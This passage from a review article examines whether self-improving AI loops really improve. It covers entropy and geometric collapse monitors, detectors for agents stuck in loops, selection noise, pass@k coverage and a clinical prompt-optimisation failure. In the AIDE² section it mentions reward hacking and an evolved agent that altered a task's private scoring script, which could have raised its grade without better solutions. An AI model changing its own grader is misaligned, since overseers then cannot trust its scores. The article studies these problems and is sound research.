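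In the uncorrected loop, perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0 over the first two generations while entropy was already falling. Perplexity then rose to 208. Someone watching only perplexity at generation 2 would have thought the loop was doing well.

Entropy would not have shown which loop was degenerating. The regulated loop stayed healthy, although its entropy at generation 3 (2.63) was almost the same as the uncorrected loop's at generation 2 (2.64). Zhang's threshold of half the starting entropy (1.74) would also have raised a false alarm. The loop with 10 percent real text fell below it at generation 2, but then recovered and finished with a slightly better perplexity than it started with. The loop that collapsed crossed the threshold two generations later, and had higher entropy than the 10 percent loop in each of the first three generations.

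The threshold doesn't clearly beat a simple perplexity alarm either. In the uncorrected loop, entropy crossed the threshold at generation 4, three generations before visible collapse by Zhang's definition, at generation 7. An alarm set to fire when perplexity doubled from its minimum would also have fired at generation 4, and it would not have fired in the other two loops. Such a rule is easy to choose after seeing the results, though, and three runs can't establish a false alarm rate for either alarm. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing detectors at equal false alarm rates.

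Zhang's attempts to prevent collapse give another reason to doubt the value of the entropy signal. On TinyStories, adjusting the share of synthetic text in response to entropy ended with a perplexity of 11.9, compared with millions in the uncorrected loop. But a randomly shuffled version of the same schedule reached 11.6, and a constant 27 percent of synthetic text reached 10.9. Using less synthetic text was enough to prevent collapse in this setting, and tying the amount to entropy brought no visible benefit. Zhang argues that regulation would be more useful where data quality changes or where nobody knows a safe mixture in advance, which is plausible but untested here.

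He also used saved models from one run to test whether early intervention makes repair easier. After a short repair with 0.5 percent real text, the models from generations 2, 4, 6 and 8 had perplexities of 64, 57, 92 and 124. A longer repair with 10 percent real text brought all four to between 37 and 41. Waiting until after generation 4 made the short repair less effective, but even the later models partly recovered with the longer one, contrary to the view that collapse is nearly irreversible. All four still had higher perplexity than the regulated loops, which ended near 12.

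### A measure based on geometry

An operator who can see only a model's output can't calculate its entropy directly. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, instead measure how much space the embeddings of its answers occupy. They turn each answer into a vector v of 384 numbers and add up the products of these vectors with themselves:

G = Σ v vᵀ

The result, called a Gram matrix, has 384 eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ₃₈₄, which measure how far the vectors extend in 384 independent directions. The score is the logarithm of the matrix's determinant:

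log det G = ln λ₁ + ln λ₂ + … + ln λ₃₈₄

If the answers start to follow a few templates, their vectors vary little in some directions. The corresponding eigenvalues approach zero, and the score falls steeply. Gu and colleagues add a small constant to each eigenvalue to keep the logarithm finite, and correct for the number of answers. The score is closely related to entropy, since the entropy of a Gaussian distribution is half the log-determinant of its covariance plus a constant.

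Every generation answers the same prompts with the same sampling settings and random seeds. The same embedding model converts the answers into vectors, and the score uses the same selection of answers each time.

Gu and colleagues ran two loops of OPT-125m for 50 generations on entirely synthetic technical text. In each generation, the first loop trained the original model afresh on the latest synthetic text, while the second continued training the previous generation's model. By the end, the score had fallen by 151 in the first loop and by 1,537 in the second. The geometric mean of the eigenvalues across the 384 directions therefore shrank to about 67 percent of its original value in the first loop and about 2 percent in the second.

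The score worked less well as an early warning. By generation 6 it had fallen by 135 in the mild loop and 156 in the severe one, and in some earlier generations it had fallen further in the mild loop. The two loops separated clearly only at generation 7. The severe loop's score was down 656 at generation 11, only 266 at generation 16, and 1,223 at generation 20, so an operator who checked at generation 16 could have wrongly concluded that the loop was recovering.

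Gu and colleagues also calculated an upper bound that makes no assumption about the answers they leave out of the score. In the severe loop, this bound stayed near zero in the early generations, then jumped at generation 19 while the main score was falling. They treat the gap between the two as a sign of early collapse, but the bound alone would have given no warning.

The mild loop is also mild only by this measure. Wording became much more repetitive in both loops: distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are different, fell from 0.73 to 0.33 in the mild loop and from 0.72 to 0.25 in the severe one. The experiment can't show how much quality the loops lost, because Gu and colleagues deliberately left out perplexity and didn't test the models on any task.

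### From small retrained models to frontier agents

These experiments show that recursive training can remove rare content, that original data can limit the damage, and that perplexity may improve shortly before a collapse. They don't give thresholds for much larger systems. Hodel and West estimate that today's leading models have on the order of trillions of weights, roughly ten thousand times as many as OPT-125m, and that these models' training data is about a million times the size of the Wikipedia collection.

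It isn't clear in which direction this difference would change the results. In the simple models of Suresh and colleagues, larger samples slow forgetting. But when Hodel and West increased model size from 125 million to 350 million weights, collapse became more severe in loops with only one or two models. Neither result supports a confident prediction for models at frontier scale.

A more important difference is that many agents keep their weights fixed while they run. The agent's notes and history may fill up with repetition or false conclusions, but no model is being retrained on an earlier model's output. Rare knowledge stays in the weights, and an operator can restore the original behaviour by clearing the context and undoing changes to the agent's files and harness. A model that has lost rare knowledge through retraining needs outside data or an earlier copy of its weights to recover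 it.

Perplexity and entropy can still change during such a run, because the context changes the model's predictions. An agent may become very certain of its next step after seeing a relevant error message or the same failed command twenty times. To separate the effect of accumulated context from that of the current task, an operator could use Gu and colleagues' protocol. The operator would copy the agent at intervals, give each copy the same prompts, and compare its answers with those of a copy whose memory is empty. None of these experiments used this protocol with a long-running agent.

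The results on recursive training apply more directly when developers train the next model on text or code that agents wrote. Even then, a fall in entropy may reflect healthy narrowing if the developers keep only work that passed an outside check.

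## When do repeated actions mean that an agent is stuck?

An agent whose weights stay fixed can still get stuck, and this is often easiest to see in its action log. It may call the same tool repeatedly, cycle through the same few actions, or keep returning to the same idea in new words. Each pattern needs a different detector.

### Repeated calls and repeated sequences

The simplest detector looks for exact repeats. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, reduce each step t to a signature that combines the tool call aₜ with the observation oₜ that came back:

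xₜ = (κ(aₜ), oₜ)

The function κ removes differences in spacing and argument order. A step is an exact repeat if its signature matches that of any earlier step in the run. In one log, an agent counting clusters of online servers on a grid ran the same search for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time. The result couldn't change until the agent marked that server as visited, which it did later in the run.

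Chen and colleagues report that OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, has a stricter rule. It raises an alarm only after four identical calls in a row all return identical results, so it misses an agent that cycles through three different actions.

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, searched for such cycles in a simulated puzzle, where an agent had up to 20 moves to unlock four joints that block one another. They counted any sequence of three or more actions that occurred at least twice, then chose the non-overlapping set of sequences that covered most of the run. Success was lower where more runs contained such sequences (correlation −0.69).

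Short sequences can also recur by chance. Four joints allow only 64 sequences of three moves, so an agent moving at random for 20 moves would produce about two matching pairs. When an agent has few possible actions, a sequence detector needs to use longer sequences or compare the number of repeats with the number expected by chance.

### Reworded reasoning

Suppose an agent writes "the date parser must be wrong" and later "I suspect the code that reads dates". The sentences express the same idea but share only one of their twelve distinct words, so their word overlap is only 0.08. Their embeddings would probably be much more similar. An operator could compare the embedding of each reasoning step with those of all earlier steps, much as Kong and colleagues compared blocks of conversation, and flag a step that is too similar to an old one. But "the test now passes" and "the test still fails"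 may also have similar embeddings, so this check could flag a breakthrough as a repeat.

*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) tested two other monitors on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. In the first, the model reads the agent's last three steps at regular intervals and labels the agent as on track, looping, drifting or stuck. If necessary, it adds advice to the agent's context. The monitoring took about 11 percent of total running time. Khan and Khan report that it cut word overlap between consecutive steps by 52 to 62 percent on tasks that invite circular reasoning, such as the liar paradox, but didn't reduce repetition on average across six varied tasks.

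The second monitor is a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while writing. The probe averages each of the 2,560 numbers from one layer over the last ten tokens and estimates the probability that the reasoning has degraded. It needs no extra model call, and Khan and Khan measured no added running time. Its best AUROC was 0.84, meaning it ranked a degraded step above a healthy one 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

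That score is weak evidence because it comes from only 35 examples, ten of them degraded, and is the best result from four layers. The labels also came from the first monitor, so the probe was trained to predict another model's labels. In a later round, only 3 of 32 examples were degraded, too few to calculate the score. Probes may still be able to detect reworded repetition with little compute, but these results are not enough to set a reliable alarm threshold.

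### Polling or stuck?

Even an exact repeat can be useful. Suppose an agent starts 900 tests on another machine and asks for their status every five minutes. The table shows two versions of this run. In run B, the other machine crashed just before 10:00, but its last status message is still in place.

| Time | Run A: reply | Run A: tests finished | Run B: reply | Run B: tests finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
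| 10:00 | "running" | 210 | "running" | 210 |
| 10:05 | "running" | 540 | "running" | 210 |
| 10:10 | "finished" | 900 | "running" | 210 |
| 10:15 | (no call) | 900 | "running" | 210 |

At 10:05 the two logs are identical, and the exact-repeat rule flags both. In run A this is a false alarm, since the tests are advancing and the agent is right to wait. The four-in-a-row rule avoids the false alarm, but it doesn't flag run B until 10:15, and it would also flag a healthy run whose tests took a little longer. The number of finished tests differs between the runs at 10:05, but the agent's call doesn't return it, so a monitor that can read the state of the task has an advantage over one that reads only the agent's log.

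A detector that ignored the replies would raise many more false alarms. Chen and colleagues examined the repeated calls of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and found that about 30 percent had returned something new.

### Memory compression as a cause

Long runs don't fit into a model's context, so many harnesses replace older history with a summary. Chen and colleagues measured how this affects repetition on 300 tasks from CodeGym, which turns coding problems into sequences of tool calls. With its full history, Qwen3-8B made at least one exact repeat in 29.0 percent of runs. This rose to 57.3 percent when the harness summarised any history longer than 4,096 tokens, and to 64.7 percent with a limit of 2,048. The rate for the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro also rose, from 33.1 to 61.9 percent on the 139 tasks long enough to trigger compression.

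To test whether forgetting caused the repeated calls, researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at 300 points and had it choose its next action with and without the record of its latest call. The model repeated that call in 3.3 percent of samples with the record and 48.8 percent without it.

Forgetting can't explain all the repeats, though. Even under compression, 25.2 percent of runs repeated a call that was still word for word in the context. Adding a ledger of past actions to the summary didn't help, as 62.7 percent of those runs contained a repeat. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, repeated itself in about 44 percent of runs with or without compression.

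Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, found that agents repeated actions for two different reasons under compression, where the agent relies on a short working memory that it rewrites after every step. The team tested seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks, with and without compression. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which often answered without looking at the data, mostly checked results they already had. 81 percent of their repeats concerned a value still in memory. On one question, GPT-5.5 had recorded its answer by the ninth call, then took about 300 more actions to check it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, which tended to give up early, mostly fetched information again after a rewrite dropped it. Only 14 percent of their repeats checked a value still in memory.

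An agent may repeat an action because it has lost the result or because it keeps checking a result it already has. The log can look the same in both cases, but the first agent needs a better memory and the second needs a rule for when to stop.

With compression, GPT-5.5 looped more often on longer tasks, in 22 percent of runs on tasks of one to three steps and 70 percent on tasks of eleven or more. Sourati and colleagues don't define looping where they report these figures, but elsewhere they count a run as a long loop if it reaches 100 model calls. The length of the agent's uncompressed run on the same task predicted looping fairly well (an AUROC of 0.79), but the agent's general habits predicted looping no better than chance. A false alarm rate measured on short tasks may therefore be badly wrong for an agent that runs for days.

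### How well repeats predict failure

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on CodeGym show how well an alarm that fires at the first exact repeat would detect failing runs. Chen and colleagues' percentages imply that 103 of its 300 runs with compression contained a repeat. Of those 103 runs, 49 failed, compared with 23 of the other 197. The alarm would have caught 49 of the 72 failures (68 percent). It would also have fired in 54 of the 228 successful runs (24 percent), so more than half of its alarms would have been false.

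A repeated action was a weaker sign of failure for Qwen3-8B, which failed in 85 percent of runs with a repeat and 68 percent of those without one. Ending its runs when a stuck detector fired lowered its success rate from 25.1 to 21.7 percent, probably because some of those runs would have recovered, though a difference this small could also be chance.

Repeats may also be more a symptom of difficulty than a cause of failure. Hard tasks take longer, and repeats become more common as a run goes on. Under compression, exact repeats made up 4 percent of Qwen3-8B's first five steps but 43 percent of steps 15 to 19.

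Chen and colleagues compared exact repeats with looser patterns in runs with full history. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of failure in tasks with the pattern divided by the odds in tasks without it, so a value above 1 means that failure was more likely in tasks with the pattern.

| Pattern | Share of tasks | Odds ratio for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Same call, same observation | 28.6% | 1.62 |
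| Same call, new observation | 30.0% | 2.00 |
| Nearly the same call | 75.7% | 0.68 |
| Different call, observation already seen | 52.3% | 0.69 |
| Arguments that alternate (A, B, A) | 3.3% | 3.10 |

Nearly identical calls were more common in solved tasks than in failed ones, perhaps because careful exploration often means changing one argument at a time. A detector that counted these calls as repeats would flag many healthy runs. Alternating arguments had the strongest link with failure, but they were too rare for a detector to catch many failures by looking for them.

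In the second row, a repeated call with a new observation was associated with failure at least as strongly as an exact repeat was. An agent that applies an edit, tests it, removes the edit and tests again will see the result change every time without getting any closer to a solution. As with the status checks, a changed observation is a reason to hold off on flagging an agent as stuck, but it doesn't show that the agent is making progress.

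### Loops without a limit

Some agents can get stuck because their code never forces them to stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a program designed to find such faults before an agent runs. It reads a project's source code and maps how model calls, tool calls, retries and handoffs between agents can lead to one another. It then looks for cycles that include a costly operation or make stored data grow, and checks whether a limit, such as a maximum number of turns, covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit.

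Hou and colleagues ran a code analysis on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub. It found 340 possible faults, which a language model narrowed to 74. Human reviewers confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects. The most common were unlimited retries, unlimited tool calls and conversations between agents with no maximum length. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, for example, when the model returns an empty reply, the code adds a request for "a real output" and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

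The 47 projects are 0.7 percent of the total, but that is probably an undercount, because the scan covers only eight agent frameworks and only faults that are visible in the code. The results also don't show how often these agents failed to stop, since a loop without a limit may still end normally every time. Even an agent with a limit can be stuck until it reaches that limit.

The NVIDIA example would also be hard to detect from a log of model calls. Each attempt adds another message to the history, so no two calls have exactly the same input.

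### Fewer repeats without more progress

Chen and colleagues trained models to stop repeating themselves. They paired each repeated action with the first later action that broke the repetition, and trained the models to prefer the later one. Under compression, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs with a repeat fell from 57.3 to 6.1 percent, and the average run fell from 15 steps to fewer than five. Its success rate barely changed, from 25.1 to 25.9 percent. At points where the original model had repeated itself, the trained model often just submitted an answer.

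A variant with a higher learning rate repeated itself in only 0.7 percent of runs, the lowest rate in the study, but it took an average of 1.6 steps per task and solved only 19.3 percent of them. Reducing repetition can help, since the same training raised the success of two larger Qwen models by about seven percentage points. But you couldn't have told from the repeat rate which models had improved.

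A harness can also hide repetition. In another test, the harness refused to run any call that the agent had already made and returned the earlier result with a warning. The share of tasks in which an exact repeat ran fell to 5.7 percent. But the agent proposed an old call in 71.3 percent of tasks, about as often as before, and its success rate stayed the same. A monitor therefore needs to record the actions an agent proposes as well as those the harness carries out.

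Repetition can even fall because an agent is misinformed. Zenkri and Brock gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, false reports about the outcome of its moves in the puzzle. When 40 percent of the reports were false, repeated sequences were about a quarter less common, and the success rate almost tripled from 23 percent. The false reports probably disrupted the agent's routine, and they certainly didn't help it understand the puzzle.

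Repeated actions can identify some stuck agents, especially when the state of the task isn't changing either. But a lack of repetition is weak evidence of progress, because an agent could try a new and useless repair at every step.

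## Which rises in task success are real gains?

A rising task success score is better evidence of capability than variety or entropy, but it can be misleading in four ways. The agent may have used more compute. The loop may have selected a version that got lucky on the test, or one that suits only the tasks used to select it. The average may also have risen while performance on one part of the work collapsed.

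### Equal budgets

Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of solving a task at each attempt, and a checker can recognise a correct solution. With two independent attempts, the agent's chance of success rises to 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent, and with five it rises to 83 percent, even though its chance at each attempt has not changed.

*AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can design better AI algorithms, rules this out with a strict version of the matched comparison that Zhou and colleagues recommend. The baseline is the project's original code. On tasks that involve training, the original code and the agent's version run for twelve hours each on the same hardware, and the same evaluator scores both, so the only difference is the source code.

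Agents given equal budgets can spend very different amounts. In *RSIGym* (2026), six research agents each had $500 per run to improve a model on five benchmarks, and their total spending ranged from $162 to $2,084. Anthropic's Opus 5 got the best overall result while spending less than its successor, Opus 5.5. When the experimenters doubled the budget in four cases, one score rose clearly, two rose slightly and one didn't improve. More compute doesn't guarantee a higher score, but we can't tell what caused a rise without accounting for it.

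Equal-budget comparisons are rare in research on systems that improve other systems. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) found four studies, 15 percent of those it counted, that gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting point and budget. In one such comparison, the later improver added 7.2 points and the original 4.9.

### The best of 99 equal candidates

Lucky selection is easiest to see when there is nothing to find. Suppose a loop tests 99 new versions of an agent, all equally good. Each score is the true level plus random noise, which comes from the model's sampling and from chance events in the run. The loop keeps the version with the highest score. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the winner's score will exceed its true level by an average of

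σ × ∫ n x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where n is the number of candidates, φ is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ is the probability of a value below x. For n = 99 this is about 2.5σ. It is 0.56σ for two candidates, 1.5σ for ten and 3.2σ for a thousand. If σ is 2 percentage points, the best of the 99 will look 5 points better than it is.

Testing the winner again removes this error, because the noise in the new test did not affect which candidate was selected. Running every candidate four times and averaging the scores halves the error.

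Only new tasks can show whether the winning version does better beyond the tasks used to select it. A trick that works every time on those tasks and nowhere else would also pass a second test on them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) defines the real improvement of version B over version A as V(B) − V(A), where V is the average score over the whole population of tasks. But the loop uses the same fixed sample of those tasks in every round to choose among several candidates. After a few rounds, the current version has been selected several times on that sample, so its score there predicts its performance on other tasks less and less reliably.

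Some methods of self-improvement also make results noisier. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) found that adding a memory increased the variance between runs in 17 of 24 cases, and by more than half in 11 of them. An agent's memory depends on how its earlier tasks happened to go, so small differences between runs can grow. The experiments also showed the value of a strong baseline. An agent built on GPT-5-mini without memory outperformed the memory-based agents in earlier papers, and adding memory to it brought no consistent gain.

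### Eight days of AIDE²

AIDE², the system whose agents converged on one answer to the weather task, is the best-documented case of a loop that improved an agent. In each cycle, an outer agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 proposes a rewrite of the current research agent's code. The rewritten agent then works on a fixed set of tasks, such as training models and solving programming-contest problems. The research agent always runs on Gemini 3 Flash and has a fixed dollar budget per task for tokens and running code. On each task, it sees a public score while it works, then submits one solution, which the system scores on private data. The rewrite replaces the current agent only if its average private score is higher.

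Srikanth and colleagues report an eight-day run in which the loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score, so the private data affected the selection.

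The rise in the grade is weak evidence on its own. The final figure of 0.778 is by design the highest grade in the run, so selection has probably inflated it. The seven acceptances are also less impressive than they seem. If all 100 agents were equally good, the kth grade would have a 1 in k chance of being the highest so far. The expected number of acceptances would be

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

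and about one run in nine would have seven or more. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, which is well within what noise alone could produce.

The timing of the acceptances is more encouraging. Noise produces most of its record scores early, but five of the seven acceptances came at step 28 or later, where noise would produce about 1.3 on average. This is only suggestive, because step 28 is a cutoff chosen after seeing the results. (Some rewrites failed to run and received no grade, which makes both expected numbers slightly too high.)

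The final agent also contains a fix to one task's private scoring script, which had crashed whenever any test case failed. The fix was sensible, but it could have raised the grade even if the agent's solutions had not improved.

Scores on external benchmarks are much better evidence, because they did not affect which rewrites survived. Each agent attempted 10 optimisation problems from programming contests (ALE-Bench) ten times each, 22 machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) three times each, and 18 research projects with existing code (FML-Bench) three times each. The table gives mean scores with one standard error.

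| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest performance) | MLE-Bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | FML-Bench (improvement, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| Rewritten agent, step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Rewritten agent, step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-engineered agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent beat the starting agent by more than three standard errors of the difference on ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. Its advantage over the human-engineered agent is less certain. It won clearly on ALE-Bench, but the human-engineered agent did no better than the starting agent there. Its lead on MLE-Bench was about one standard error, and the two were practically equal on FML-Bench. Its lead on the fourth benchmark, the weather task, was large, but each agent had only three runs.

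The grade also didn't consistently predict which of the two rewritten agents would perform better. The later one had the higher grade, but the earlier one scored slightly better on MLE-Bench and the weather task. The second half of the run brought a clear gain only on ALE-Bench.

Part of the improvement came from fixing a simple weakness in the starting agent, which put its whole history into every prompt. Five of its FML-Bench runs ended early because the prompt no longer fit into the model's context. The final agent used a short summary instead. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks, so it could take more steps for the same money. This still counts as a capability gain, since the agent did more with an equal budget, but a better-designed starting agent would have left less room for improvement.

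The new harness also helped models that were not used in the selection. With $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash in the final harness scored 1858, more than the stronger Claude Fable 5 in the original harness (1796). The original harness was again at a disadvantage, because context limits ended 48 of its ALE-Bench runs early at this budget. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5's score barely changed with the new harness.

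| Other explanation | Control | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | The same cap for every agent | FML-Bench capped steps, not money |
| A better model | The same model within each comparison | Little |
| Lucky selection | New runs after the selection | Only three runs per task, except on ALE-Bench |
| Fit to the selection tasks | Four benchmarks outside the loop | Three contain familiar kinds of task |
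| A misleading average | Separate scores for each benchmark | Individual tasks may have got worse |

AIDE² therefore produced a real capability gain over its starting agent, and reward hacking also fell in a separate test. However, the external results come from a single run, the one with the most accepted rewrites. All five authors work at Weco AI, which develops research agents and built the human-engineered baseline, so a replication by another group would be valuable. The paper's test of whether a rewritten agent is also better at improving agents was inconclusive.

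### Solving tasks more often or solving new ones

A higher success rate on new tasks can mean that an agent solves more kinds of problem, or that it solves the same problems more reliably. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability p at each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If training raises a model's pass@1 on a problem from 5 to 60 percent, its pass@50 rises only from 92 to nearly 100 percent. Even before training, the model could almost always solve the problem if it had fifty attempts and a way to recognise the right one.

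Such a gain is still valuable. Someone who asks a medical question and can't check the answer benefits from a higher pass@1, not a higher pass@50. Greater reliability on new tasks can be a capability gain, but it is different from wider coverage, which means that the system can solve more problems at least some of the time.

Coverage can shrink while the average success rate rises. Suppose a model solves problem A 30 percent of the time and problem B 5 percent of the time. After training, it solves A 95 percent of the time and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 17.5 to 47.5 percent, while average pass@50 falls from 96 to 50 percent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls this pass@k inversion and predicts that the losses will fall mainly on problems the original model rarely solved.

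*Flat-RLVR* (2026) reveals such losses by sampling each problem 256 times from both models and sorting the problems into four groups: solvable by both, by neither, only by the new model, or only by the old one. Two models with the same average can differ greatly in the last two groups.

### Faster search with the same coverage

With real language models, nobody can list everything a system could produce, so its exact coverage is unknown. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) avoids this problem by using a set of programs small enough to list in full. Each program has eight true-or-false inputs and seven gates arranged in a tree. Each gate can be AND, OR or XOR, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 programs, all with different behaviour. A search procedure has to find the one program whose outputs match a hidden table.

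The first version proposed programs in a fixed order until a verifier accepted one, which took 1,094 verifier calls on average. In the second version, for each wrong program, the verifier returned an input that made it fail, and the search skipped every later candidate that failed on that input. The second version needed 10.42 calls on average.

Both versions solved all 2,187 tasks. The feedback could never eliminate a correct program, so the second version found the same solutions with about a hundredth of the calls. The drop in calls exaggerates the saving in compute, because Lu didn't count the work the second version did to check candidates against the stored inputs.

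Changing what the search may edit does affect coverage. If the search can edit only the four gates nearest the inputs, and the others stay fixed at AND, it can produce only 81 programs. None of them computes "the first four inputs are all true, or the last four are", so no search strategy can solve that task. Letting the search edit the top gate makes the task solvable.

Wider coverage can also lower a score. Suppose an operator tests the first version on the original 81 tasks, with a limit of 100 verifier calls. With four editable gates, it solves them all. With seven, it has to search through 2,187 programs and finds the right one within the limit only about 5 percent of the time. An operator who looked only at the success rate would think the system had become much worse, although it can now solve 27 times as many tasks.

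### Does reinforcement learning extend coverage?

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. Researchers disagree about whether it lets language models solve new problems or mainly makes them more reliable on problems they can already solve. Yue and colleagues started much of this debate in 2025, when they found that models trained with rewards for correct answers solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each (pass@1), but fewer when given hundreds of attempts (pass@k).

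Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the versions from which their training started. He divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

change in pass@1 = finishing + reliability + reach

Finishing is the effect of answering before the token limit. Reliability is the effect of being right more often when the model does finish. Reach is the effect of solving problems that the other model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the effect of the other model solving problems that this one got wrong in all eight.

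With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82 percent of the change. On problems where the trained models had done better at the lower limit, they scored 0.68 and the original models scored 0.44, but the original models reached 0.80 when given about 64,000 tokens. Much of the apparent gain in reasoning therefore came from using fewer tokens, which helps when tokens are limited. Where the original models already had enough tokens, most of the gain came from greater reliability.

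Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, Yang found real differences on just five. The original model solved most of the others when given more attempts. The study is a single-author preprint, and nearly all its models have 7 billion weights or fewer. One physics set left out problems that a related model never solved, which limits how much reach could be measured on it, but a larger set without this filter gave much the same result.

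A likely reason for the small reach is that a model learns nothing from a reward for the final answer until it gets one right. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports that for seven of eight kinds of physics problem in which a familiar formula stops applying, none of about 8,500 attempts earned a reward, so training had no success to reinforce. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, a model may need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on what it learned before.

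Partial credit can help a model learn tasks that it fails in every sampled attempt. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes an experiment on programming tasks of this kind. The experimenters first rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed, then only for passing them all. Complete solutions stayed below 1 percent for about 450 training steps, but by the end the model solved nearly all the tasks. With only the all-or-nothing reward from the start, it failed to learn.

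*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also reports that more detailed rewards raised the probability of a target behaviour from about 0.5 percent to nearly 50 percent. This is weaker evidence of wider coverage, because at 0.5 percent the original model already had a 92 percent chance of producing the behaviour at least once in 500 attempts.

Agents that use tools may also gain more coverage than models that answer in one go. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts and the number of interactions allowed in each. The trained agent's advantage grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. Supervised training on matched data reduced coverage on the same tasks, which suggests that the gain came from the agent's own exploration. More attempts can't easily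 replace a good sequence of actions, because each action changes what the agent sees next.

The two sides are partly describing the same process at different scales. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can make small steps reliable enough to combine into solutions that the original model lacked. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the model gets each right half the time. It will complete the task in about 0.1 percent of attempts, and its chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts (pass@50) will be about 5 percent. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90 percent, the model will complete the task in about 35 percent of attempts, and pass@50 will be almost 100 percent. Someone limited to fifty attempts would therefore find the task newly solvable, even though the model could already do each step some of the time before training.

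Coverage measured by sampling depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 4 percent chance of solving a problem will fail 64 times in a row about 7 percent of the time, so 64 failures don't prove that it can't solve the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) recommends comparing the original and trained models' whole pass@k curves, especially where k is large. If the trained model's curve ends close to the original's or below it, training has mostly changed the likelihood of solutions the original model could already produce. If the trained model solves problems that the original didn't solve at the same large k, coverage has grown.

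On current evidence, rewards for final answers alone mostly improve reliability, while partial credit and interaction with tools can extend coverage. Coding loops often have both, because tests and error messages show how far a failed attempt got. The limits found in mathematics and physics may therefore not apply to coding loops.

### An average that hid a failure

A rising average can hide a serious loss on some tasks. In *RSIGym*, one research agent had an overall index of 0.33, up from its predecessor's 0.21, but scored lower on two of the five benchmarks. Such a loss is harder to notice when it affects only rare cases within a single test.

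*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Massachusetts General Hospital. The system, Pythia, used the model Llama 3.1 70B to decide whether a clinical note mentioned a symptom. After each round, other agents explained the errors and rewrote the prompt. Pythia revised its prompts using half of a set of 400 notes labelled by clinicians, and the researchers tested those prompts on the other half over seven rounds.

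Only 3 percent of the notes mentioned brain fog, a symptom of Long COVID. In rounds 3 and 6, the system found none of these cases in the test notes, yet its accuracy was between 95 and 97 percent. A program that always answered "no" would have been about 97 percent accurate.

Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the system finds, exposed the failure immediately. It swung between 0 and 100 percent over the seven rounds, as attempts to reduce false alarms made the system miss real cases and attempts to find those cases went too far the other way. Cagan and colleagues also used the F1 score, which ignores correct "no" answers:

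F1 = 2 × true positives ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, round 1 | F1, round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

Scores for all three symptoms ended lower than they started. Cagan and colleagues say the decline was worse for rarer symptoms, but their figures don't fully support this, since shortness of breath was the most common symptom and its score fell far more than the score for chest pain. The brain-fog result is also very noisy. Only about six of the 200 notes (3%) were positive for brain fog, so one note changes sensitivity by about 17 percentage points.

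The team tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that told the system to change direction whenever a round brought no improvement. For brain fog, this raised the best F1 on the notes used for revision to 0.47, but F1 on the test notes was zero. The second was a selector agent that let all seven rounds finish and chose the prompt with the best F1 on the notes used for revision. This avoided the collapse, but the agent chose the first round's prompt for all three symptoms, discarding all later revisions. For brain fog, the chosen prompt scored 0.25 on the test notes, while the second round's prompt would have scored 0.44.

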